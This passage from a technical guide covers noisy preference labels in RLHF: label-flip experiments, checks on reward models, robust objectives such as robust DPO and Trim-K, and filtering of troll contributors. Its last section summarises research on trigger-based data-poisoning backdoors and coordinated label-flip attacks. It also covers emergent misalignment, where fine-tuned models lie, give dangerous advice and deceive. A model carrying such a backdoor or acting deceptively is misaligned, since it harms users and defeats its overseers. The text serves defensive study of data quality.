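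*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) also found that wrong labels affect accuracy and score gaps differently. The researchers flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but the researchers judged that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong. At 30% flips, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves 55%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

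It isn't clear that larger models tolerate more flipped labels, so a project shouldn't count on a bigger model to make up for bad ones. The formula predicts that every score gap halves by the time 25% of labels are flipped, but the 2-billion-parameter model's gap lasted longer. Wu suggests that the model's capacity explains this, though the two models also differ in design and learning rate. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the two smaller base models on all four datasets.

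### Flips on close pairs

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps (clear pairs) in one version and those with the smallest (close pairs) in the other. Flipping the clear pairs left the average score gap largely intact, while flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated it in both models. The smaller model reversed its ranking of 23% of the test pairs after flips on clear pairs and 40% after flips on close pairs, almost as many as after 50% random flips (44%).

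Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. As in DPO, the better the model already predicts a label, the less weight that label has in training. Once the model scores one answer 3 points above the other, a correct label on that pair has a weight of about 5%, compared with about 50% for a near tie. Close pairs also teach fine distinctions that the rest of the data may not cover, such as which of two polite replies gives the better boiling time. Random flips leave most labels on close pairs correct, so the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. Wu instead flipped the labels on all of the closest 30% of pairs, which left few correct labels on close pairs.

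This explanation is incomplete. A *flipped* label on a clear pair has a weight of about 95%, so it should push the model strongly in the wrong direction. By the formula above, reversing a preference of 95% to 5% changes the recorded votes far more than reversing one of 55% to 45%. Wu also doesn't say which model's scores determined which pairs were close. Someone should repeat this experiment before anyone relies on the size of the difference.

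The case that patterned errors are worse than random ones is stronger. A dataset with 20% of its labels flipped might have 5% flipped on three-quarters of its pairs and 65% on the rest. In that last quarter, the wrong answer wins most of the votes, so collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, and the accuracy of models trained with DPO fell sharply as flips increased. A coordinated group could create such a pattern on purpose, but volunteers who vote for the longer answer without reading would create one too.

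Honest mistakes are also more common when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* calculates how often annotators would choose the better of two answers from the same language model, assuming the answers' scores follow a bell curve. They would be right about 67% of the time if the scores had a standard deviation of 1, and 84% if it were about 3.2. A project can therefore reduce the error rate of the same volunteers by showing them answers that differ more in quality.

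### Choosing the best of 64 answers

To test how flipped labels affect the answers a reward model selects, Wu used another language model to generate 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained at each flip rate then selected the highest-scoring answer from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored the selected answers.

When the selecting model had also trained on unaltered labels, choosing among the candidates raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where the selected answers were no better than random picks. The flips must have changed the order of the candidates' scores, not only narrowed the gaps between them, because narrowing every gap would leave the same answer on top.

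Every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of its labels flipped, gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were random, since the highest of 64 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rise in reward scores during selection is therefore not evidence that the answers improved.

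The judge was also a reward model trained on the same dataset, so it probably shared some mistakes with the uncorrupted selector and exaggerated that selector's advantage. But Wu expects the damage to be greater in full reinforcement learning, where the assistant keeps changing to earn higher scores.

### Why another study found less harm

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on the HelpSteer2 dataset, which rates each pair of answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). They replaced some of the ratings with random ones before training, then tested the models on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. They describe the model trained with 25% of the ratings replaced as competitive with the one trained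 on clean data.

Replacing 25% of the ratings with random ones reverses fewer preferences than flipping 25% of them. A random draw from the seven ratings favours the right answer three times in seven, the wrong one three times in seven, and neither one time in seven, so the replacement reverses only about 11% of the preferences.

| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
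|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

"Competitive" is also a generous description of the RewardBench result. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, which means about a quarter more errors, and on the reasoning questions it fell from 80.4% to 72.2%. Accuracy on RM-Bench did not change, but the original model was already close to guessing on the code (51.5%) and mathematics (55.8%) questions, so its accuracy there had little room to fall.

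The two studies roughly agree on accuracy. With about a tenth of the preferences reversed, accuracy fell by 0.9 points in Wu's experiment. In this one, it fell by 3.9 points on one benchmark and not at all on the other. Wu's more alarming result is about the gaps between scores, which these benchmarks don't measure. They test only whether the better answer gets the higher score, so every gap could fall from 2 to 1 without changing the results. The benchmarks are somewhat reassuring for a developer who only needs to rank answers, but one who uses the scores in reinforcement learning should also check the gaps.

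Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving ratings one level up or down. Even when they moved every rating, the averages stayed close to the originals, at 84.6% and 64.7%. A one-level change can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. Volunteers who confuse "better" with "slightly better" are therefore much less of a problem than volunteers who pick the wrong answer.

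### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Nobody knows the true labels in a real preference dataset, so estimates of its error rate depend heavily on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's predictions, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. HH-RLHF has exactly half that many training pairs (160,800), so the researchers apparently split each pair and labelled the preferred reply good and the other bad.

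This would produce many false alarms. Suppose someone prefers "seven minutes, then cool it in cold water" to "seven minutes". The shorter answer gets a "bad" label although nothing is wrong with it. A classifier given only that answer may classify it as good, and Cleanlab may then flag the "bad" label even though it correctly records the person's preference.

The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues report rates between 1.4% and 6.1% for three datasets where they could use a separate rating for each answer. Like HH-RLHF, SHP consists of comparisons, in this case between Reddit replies, and its rate is 48%. A classifier that guessed would disagree with about half the labels, so the 39% figure is a poor estimate of how many pairs in HH-RLHF are labelled the wrong way round.

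Two other methods suggest about 25%. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) trained a model with a method that largely ignores labels the model finds very unlikely, then estimated the share of wrong labels from how much of the data still fitted the model. In a test on film reviews with a known share of labels flipped, their estimates were accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. When the true rate was 40%, the method estimated 24% with its default setting and between 25% and 44% with other settings. Its estimate of 25% for HH-RLHF could therefore be too low.

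*RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on the human labels disagreed with 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Reversing those labels improved DPO results on both datasets, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced.

The similar figures only weakly confirm each other, because both methods count labels to which a model assigns low probability, including honest votes on close pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the pairs their method flagged and found that many involved harmful requests where both replies gave the requested information. An annotator choosing between two bad replies has no clearly right answer.

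Comparing different people's labels doesn't give a more precise estimate of the noise. Wu reports that researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators about 63% of the time, and infers 10–15% noise from this. But if both groups erred independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of nearly 25%.

Wu's experimental flips were added to data that already contained errors. If 10–15% of the original labels were wrong, the smaller model's score gap halved when 23–26% of all labels were wrong. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, it halved at about 33%. A project's total error rate therefore isn't directly comparable with Wu's 16.3%, which counts only the added flips.

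### Checks on a trained reward model

Random flips are much easier to detect from the average score gap than from accuracy. Judging by the effect sizes Wu measured at 10% flips, about 60 test pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the score gaps of a model trained on flipped labels from those of a clean model. Detecting the 0.9-point drop in accuracy equally reliably would take about 11,000 pairs.

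A score gap is hard to interpret without a baseline, because different models and training settings produce scores on different scales. A project could train the same model twice with identical settings, once on votes from its most trusted contributors and once on an equal number of other votes. Smaller gaps in the second model would suggest noisier labels, although they could also mean that the second group judged pairs that were closer in quality.

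Smaller gaps can be an improvement. In one of the datasets Shen and colleagues tested, flipping 30% of the labels roughly halved the mismatch between the model's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy, because the original model was overconfident. They recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset flip some of its labels and report how the results change.

Two models can differ by chance, so it helps to train each version several times. With five runs per version, Wu's statistical test detected every flip rate, including 10%. Comparing single runs detected 10% flips in 64% of cases, and 20% or more every time. These comparisons used a version of the data without the added flips, which a volunteer project doesn't have. It can only compare parts of its own data, for example with and without the votes of new accounts.

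A project can keep some pairs with carefully checked labels out of training and use them as a clean reference set to measure against. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a set of 256 pairs of summaries, sampled across topics. Three language models checked each pair, and the researchers reversed a label only when all three marked it wrong. This is quick, but it leaves any error that even one of the models missed, so a volunteer project would do better to have people check the labels.

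With 256 pairs, an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. A set that small is enough to detect a model that has learned almost nothing, but probably not the 4.5-point drop that Wu found with 30% of labels flipped. It is much more useful for comparing score gaps.

Thumbs ratings, like safety labels, need separate error rates for good and bad answers, so a reference set for thumbs should include plenty of both. *CleanRM* (2026), which trains reward models on likes, clicks and a few clean labels, lets both rates vary from answer to answer.

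People should also read some of the pairs themselves. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

When labels contain little information, a reward model may score answers by their length. In Wu's experiment, the ordinary correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with no added flips, 0.22 at 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, about the same as with no added flips, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers, was 0.39. The scores had bunched together near zero, but longer answers still tended to score higher, so a project should calculate the rank correlation as well.

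Longer answers are sometimes better, so some correlation between length and reward is reasonable. A more direct test is to check the reward model on pairs from the reference set where people preferred the shorter answer. If it gets most of these wrong but does well when the longer answer is better, it is probably rewarding length.

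## Training objectives that allow for wrong labels

Screening never finds every wrong label, so several research groups have changed the training objective to allow for those that remain. In simulations, their methods undo much of the damage from randomly flipped labels. They are less suited to volunteer data, where one person or one topic can account for most of the errors.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model's scores contradict a label. In reward modelling and DPO, the ordinary loss on a pair depends only on the margin $m$, which is the score of the answer recorded as better minus the score of the other one:

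$$\text{loss}(m) = \ln(1 + \exp(-m))$$

A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.313. Reversing the pair makes the margin −1 and the loss 1.313.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share $e$ of the labels flipped at random. They replace the ordinary loss with

$$\text{corrected loss} = \frac{(1-e) \times \text{loss on the recorded order} \;-\; e \times \text{loss on the reversed order}}{1-2e}$$

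Suppose the model scores the better answer 1 point higher, and 20% of labels are flipped. If the label on this pair is correct, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.313 - 0.2 \times 1.313}{0.6} \approx -0.02$$

and if the label is flipped, it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.313 - 0.2 \times 0.313}{0.6} \approx 1.65$$

Four in five labels are correct, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.313 using unrounded values, which equals the loss on clean data. The ordinary loss would average 0.513.

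The same thing happens at any margin. If $A$ is the loss on the true order and $B$ the loss on the reverse, the average of the numerator is

$$(1-e)\left[(1-e)A - eB\right] + e\left[(1-e)B - eA\right] = (1-2e)A$$

The terms in $B$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $A$. The correction works equally well for a separate reward model, because reward models use the same loss.

Reversing a pair always adds $m$ to its loss, so the corrected loss also equals the ordinary loss minus $\frac{e}{1-2e} \times m$. The extra term pushes every margin upwards with constant strength, including the margins on flipped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label therefore does more harm than it would in ordinary DPO. The pushes balance on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, but only if the model treats similar pairs alike. A large model that memorises individual pairs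 can keep widening the margin on a flipped one, because the extra push doesn't weaken as the margin grows. This is more likely with a small volunteer dataset.

In their main test, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. Correcting the loss of a separate reward model raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The task suited the method because the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

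They also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data without adding flipped labels. Robust DPO improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred replies by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. This test is more realistic, but the researchers chose $e$ using part of the test set, which gave robust DPO a small advantage.

### Guessing the flip rate

A real project doesn't know its flip rate. If the better answer wins a share $q$ of the recorded votes and the developer assumes a flip rate of $a$, robust DPO steers the model towards a preference of

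$$\frac{q - a}{1 - 2a}$$

This reverses the effect of random flips exactly when $a$ is right. The table shows the score gap the model would learn from plenty of data if the true gap is 2 and the true flip rate is 10%.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 1.42 |
| 5% | 1.65 |
| 10% | 2.00 |
| 15% | 2.67 |
| 20% | No limit |

At an assumed rate of 20%, the formula gives a preference of 101%. No score gap can produce a preference above 100%, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. Overestimating the rate is therefore riskier than underestimating it, which at worst leaves some of the original shrinkage.

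The flip rate is also easy to overestimate. Estimates of about 25% noise in HH-RLHF, for example, include honest votes on close pairs, which the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. When Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on this dataset, 10% worked best. The failure rate on gold questions with an obvious answer is a better starting point than the rate at which contributors disagree. If the only bad contributors are random clickers, the flip rate is half their share of the votes.

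The correction becomes useless as the flip rate nears one half, even if the developer guesses the rate well. At $e$ = 49%, the corrected losses in the example with a margin of 1 are about −24 for a correct label and 26 for a flipped one. They still average 0.313, but a small change in the number of correct or flipped labels would outweigh that average. Robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as DPO on clean data, which is 25 times at 40% flips and 2,500 times at 49%. Small errors in the guess also matter more. If the true rate is 40% and the developer assumes 45%, the correction turns an honest preference of 60% into 70%. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

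### Giving suspect labels less weight

Another approach is to reduce the influence of labels that the model finds hard to believe. An early example is R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It is now mainly of historical interest, but the idea is simple. Each pair gets its own adjustment $\delta$, which R³M adds to the margin to explain away a surprising label. A penalty of $\lambda \times \delta$ keeps most adjustments at zero. The best adjustment has a simple formula:

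$$\delta = \max\left(\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - m,\; 0\right)$$

R³M limits how strongly any one label can push the model to $\lambda$, whereas that push normally approaches 1 when the model strongly disagrees with the label. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true scores, even when people mislabel pairs on purpose, if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A volunteer site where a constant 5% of new labels are bad doesn't meet that condition.

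*When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$-\ln\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\right]$$

A small logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and their current scores. Training alternates between this regression and the assistant.

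The next table compares the pushes on a clear pair, where the model scores the better answer 3 points higher and the flip rate is 20%. It also includes conservative DPO, an earlier method by Eric Mitchell that adds the reversed loss where robust DPO subtracts it. A positive push strengthens the recorded preference, so it is harmful when the label is flipped. The last column shows the average effect on the true preference at this flip rate. On clean data it would be +0.05.

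| Method | Correct label | Flipped label | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | +0.05 |
| R³M with λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Pair-dependent loss with ε = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.004 |

Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels on average by increasing the effect of every label, whether correct or flipped. The pair-dependent loss gives flipped labels almost no weight, which is safer when a model can memorise individual pairs. But this works only if the model already has roughly the right preferences. Early in training, or on a topic where most labels are wrong, the loss could just as easily ignore the correct labels.

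The researchers tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, after removing pairs with similar ratings and flipping the labels on some of the remaining pairs. The table shows how often each trained model correctly ranked unaltered test pairs.

| Model and flip rate | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Pair-dependent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
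| Mistral 7B, 20% | 71.4% | 72.0% | 78.1% |
| Mistral 7B, 40% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

The new method's large gain, 14 points for Llama at 40% flips, came from a test that favoured it. The researchers chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features of each pair, and gave their method some of the same features. Doubling the flip rate did not change the method's accuracy, which suggests that the pattern was easy to learn. Robust DPO, which assumes random flips, stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO in every test.

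They also trained a smaller model, Pythia-1B, on the full dataset with its natural errors but no added flips. The method raised ranking accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but did not improve the model's answers. A language-model judge preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's in 66.9% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

It is often impossible to tell flipped labels from honest disagreement using votes alone. If an answer wins 70% of its votes, people might honestly be split 70–30, or they might all prefer it and 30% of the labels might be flipped. The pair-dependent method has to use features such as length to choose between these explanations. When it estimates a flip probability above 50%, it can train the model on the reverse of the recorded label. On a volunteer site, some of those labels could come from people who honestly prefer the shorter answer.

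### Matching labels and limiting what a reward model can learn

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues published a method for finding labels that conflict with those on similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about matching two sets of items with the lowest total penalty. Here, the two sets are the recorded ratings and the model's predictions. The penalty for matching a rating to a prediction is higher if they belong to answers with different meanings or if they disagree. The method matches only a fixed share of the ratings, and the rest don't affect that training step. If nine good answers about boiling eggs have a thumbs-up and a tenth has a thumbs-down, matching the thumbs-down carries a high penalty, so it probably gets left out.

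The researchers trained a small network on top of an existing Llama 3 reward model, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, from 0.089 to 0.057 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and only from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. The best competing method scored 0.066, 0.062 and 0.108 on the same datasets, so most of the improvement came from accounting for wrong labels rather than from the particular method used.

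This method works on single ratings, so it is a natural candidate for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also performed similarly when the researchers flipped 10% of one label and 20% of the other, as might happen if people give careless likes more often than careless complaints. Its weak point is choosing what share of labels to leave out, which Pan and colleagues did with Cleanlab, the program that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. On a dataset like that, the method would ignore many good labels.

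Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model instead of correcting individual labels. Their model describes each answer by the non-negative strengths of many features, and multiplies each strength by a weight that is the same for all answers. They treat strengths and weights as uncertain, and start by assuming that most are close to zero. A feature therefore needs consistent support from many labels, which a few wrong labels can't provide, before it has much effect on the score.

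Researchers trained Gemma-2B-it on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with 10% to 40% of the labels corrupted. With 40% corrupted, their method beat the ordinary loss by up to 16.7% and did about as well as ordinary training did with 10–20% corrupted. Much of this gain is a general improvement, because the method also raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% with no added noise. With the newer Gemma-2-2B-it, the gain without added noise was only 2.7 points.

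On test pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 with the ordinary loss and 0.12 with the Bayesian model. This is especially relevant to careless voters who favour long answers. But if most voters in the training data choose the longer answer, length will have the consistent support the model requires.

### Preparing for a fixed number of flips

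Most of these methods assume some regularity in the errors. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume only that an attacker can flip up to $K$ labels of their choice. They study simple models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, flipping a pair's label changes the training update by an amount that depends on how much the two answers' features differ, but not on which answer won, and that stays the same throughout training.

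A developer can therefore calculate in advance which label flips would do the most damage. The method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible effect without trying to identify which labels are wrong. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

The researchers flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 labels (30%) in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attack targeted the pairs with the largest effect, Trim-K reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, because Trim-K apparently deleted the same pairs that the attacker had flipped. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target, Trim-K reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, when both models had the same extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

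This October 2026 method guarantees a limit on the damage from any $K$ flipped labels, even if a coordinated group chooses them. The guarantee doesn't cover full language models, and it no longer applies if the developer sets $K$ too low. Setting $K$ too high makes the method discard more good data than necessary. Yang and colleagues found that when attacks were smaller than 20–30% of the labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The method also deletes the pairs whose answers differ most, which may include the easy comparisons that volunteers get right.

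### When to remove people instead

None of these methods uses the contributor's identity, which is often a volunteer project's best evidence of whether a label is wrong. Most of the tests also use errors spread at random across the dataset, whereas a troll's errors come from one person and often concern one topic.

Suppose trolls target cookery questions, which make up 5% of the pairs, and flip 80% of the labels there. All other labels are clean, so the overall flip rate is 4%. A developer measures this rate correctly and uses it in robust DPO. If 88% of honest people prefer a certain cookery answer, only 27% of the recorded labels favour it, and the correction lowers that share to 25%. For an equally popular answer on another topic, the recorded share is already correct at 88%, and the correction raises it to 91%. Both shares end up slightly further from the honest 88% because the correction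 applies the average flip rate to every topic.

Optimal transport would also struggle here, because most labels on similar answers are wrong, so the honest ones look like outliers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak against adversaries whose errors form a consistent pattern.

Removing contributors works better than correcting the loss when a few people make most of the errors. Suppose 20% of the labels in a set of 10,000 come from trolls who flip 80% of their labels, and everyone else is accurate. The overall flip rate is 16%. At that rate, close pairs need about 2.2 times as many labels, so if the developer corrects only the loss, the dataset is about as informative as 4,600 clean labels. Removing the trolls leaves 8,000 clean labels. A filter could remove the trolls along with 3,400 honest labels and still do as well as correcting the loss, provided that the honest contributors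 it removed weren't mostly people with unusual taste.

If every contributor instead flips 16% of their labels, no one is worse than the rest, so correcting the loss works better than removing contributors. It is also one of the few options for a site without accounts, such as compar:IA. Assuming a low rate of flipped labels there, such as 2–5%, would be sensible unless gold questions show more errors.

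Correcting the loss as well as filtering makes sense when filtering leaves many errors behind. In the SafetyMix experiments with ordinary trolls, the combined filter reduced 200 labels, 40% of them wrong, to 77, about 18% of them wrong. By the same rough measure, the original set was worth 8 clean labels and the filtered set 31. An 18% error rate still shrinks score gaps a good deal, so correcting the loss could help further. The developer would need to remeasure the flip rate after filtering, because using the original 40% would badly overcorrect. If only 2% of the remaining labels are flipped, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 1.86, and the correction is hardly worth the risk of overestimating the flip rate.

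A project with accounts could also combine the two approaches in one loss. The flip model in *When Human Preferences Flip* predicts errors from features of the answers, and a developer could add the contributor's score on gold questions and the time they spent on each vote as inputs. That would reduce the weight of a careless person's labels without removing them all. Capping the estimated flip probability at 50% would be safest, because training could then ignore a contributor's vote but never reverse it.

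## What bad examples do to a fine-tuned assistant

Bad demonstrations can do more harm than wrong preference labels, because the assistant learns to imitate their text. Good demonstrations usually outweigh scattered bad ones, but a few hundred bad ones that all show the same behavior can have a clear effect even in a large dataset.

### Training on everything people typed

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tried several ways of using BlenderBot 3's public conversations to train a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. They used a reward model to estimate whether each new version's replies were good, and also measured how much the replies overlapped with the lab's reference replies.

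| Training data added | Replies scored good | Overlap with reference replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Other public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All human messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All bot messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages, with users' thumbs | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot messages, labelled by a reward model trained on thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Bot messages, labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
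| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

(The versions from the third row down also used the other public datasets.)

Training on all the human messages made the chatbot worse on both measures. Trolls were probably only part of the reason. Paid raters had rated a third of these messages as bad, but most of those were irrelevant or confusing, not offensive. Even good human messages may be poor examples for a chatbot, since people talk to it differently from how they want it to talk to them. The comparison didn't include a chatbot trained only on the good human messages, so it can't separate these explanations.

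Using thumbs ratings directly gave a score of 85.1%. Scoring the data first with a reward model trained only on thumbs raised this to 89.5%, probably because the model labelled every message and smoothed out individual users' mistakes. Training then made replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. Using only the good replies gave 90.3%, almost the same as using both, so most of the gain on this score came from choosing which replies to imitate. The bad replies did help on the overlap measure, raising it from 16.6 to 17.5.

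The reward model itself produced the percentages, so a chatbot trained on its labels should score well whether or not people would agree. The overlap scores are a useful check because they don't depend on the reward model. They support the gain from training on its labels, but they fell when the researchers used thumbs directly, so the rise to 85.1% may not have been a real improvement.

Better evidence comes from the full 175-billion-parameter chatbot. Paid raters called 85.3% of its replies good before three rounds of training on scored data, and 94.4% afterward. Among public users, likes rose from 2.1% to 3.5% of replies and dislikes fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. By then, the researchers had also added a separate safety classifier and rules against repeated phrases, and were using only labels with a confidence above 80%. They discarded replies labelled good if the user had sent unsafe messages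 in the conversation. The improvement therefore reflects the whole procedure, and we can't tell from it how much any one filter contributed.

Training on general-quality scores did not make the small chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier judged 64.2% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 59.8% after training with reward-model labels. Training the model only to avoid unsafe replies worked poorly, apparently because it learned what not to say without learning what to say instead, and it often became incoherent.

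Training the model to answer hostile messages with a polite change of subject raised the share of safe replies to over 99%. But with a single stock reply, the share of replies scored good fell to 39.7%, because the model used the stock reply too often. Varying the wording and training the model not to use these replies in ordinary conversations brought the share scored good back to 90.4%, while 99.6% of replies were still safe. A developer who replaces bad answers in toxic chat logs should do something similar, and include plenty of normal answers to harmless questions.

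### Why a few consistent examples can matter

Suppose 200 of a project's 20,000 demonstrations are bad, which is 1%. If they are spread evenly over 200 topics with 100 answers each, every topic has 99 good answers and one bad one. But if all 200 are about a single obscure topic with only ten good answers, about 95% of the examples on that topic are bad, and good answers on other topics do little to correct the model on that one.

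The extreme case is a secret phrase that honest contributors never use, so every example containing it can be bad, however large the dataset grows. Researchers call the result a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether more clean data protects a model from poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, a share about 20 times as large, yet the effect was similar.

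The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of bad examples needed to teach this behavior.

The figure of 250 comes from the first stage of training, with documents of about 1,680 tokens each and a simple behaviour, so volunteer projects can't treat it as a safety threshold. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Projects should count bad contributions as well as calculate their share, particularly when the contributions resemble one another. One person can easily submit a few hundred, as the Aya contributor who submitted thousands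 of badly formatted examples showed.

Feedback can also have targeted effects. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in simulations with 7-billion-parameter models that a single user's votes can shift what a model asserts. This is another reason to limit each person's share of the data.

### When narrow bad data changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one subject can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

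According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The misalignment largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content.

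*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, offers an explanation. Language models learn to imitate many characters from their original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers can strengthen a character who would give such answers, and that character behaves badly on other subjects too. As evidence, the researchers found an internal feature linked to toxic characters. Artificially increasing it made GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

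The share of bad data needed varies widely between experiments. The OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000, while Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to a general instruction dataset and measured whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure.

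| Bad data | Model | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 75% | Mild misalignment on general questions |
| Subtly wrong health advice | GPT-4o | 25% | Mild misalignment on general questions |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 5% | Misalignment when prompts resembled the training data |
| Wrong medical advice | Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | Honesty score fell by 25% |
| Wrong medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | Honesty score fell by 8% |

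The 1% results are the most alarming but need to be replicated. On a second test, of deception, Hu and colleagues report that Llama clearly got worse only once about 30% of the data was bad. Its deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 30.6% with 30% bad data, and 26.7% with 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, which would give each one a margin of error of six or seven points, so the peak at 30% could easily be chance.

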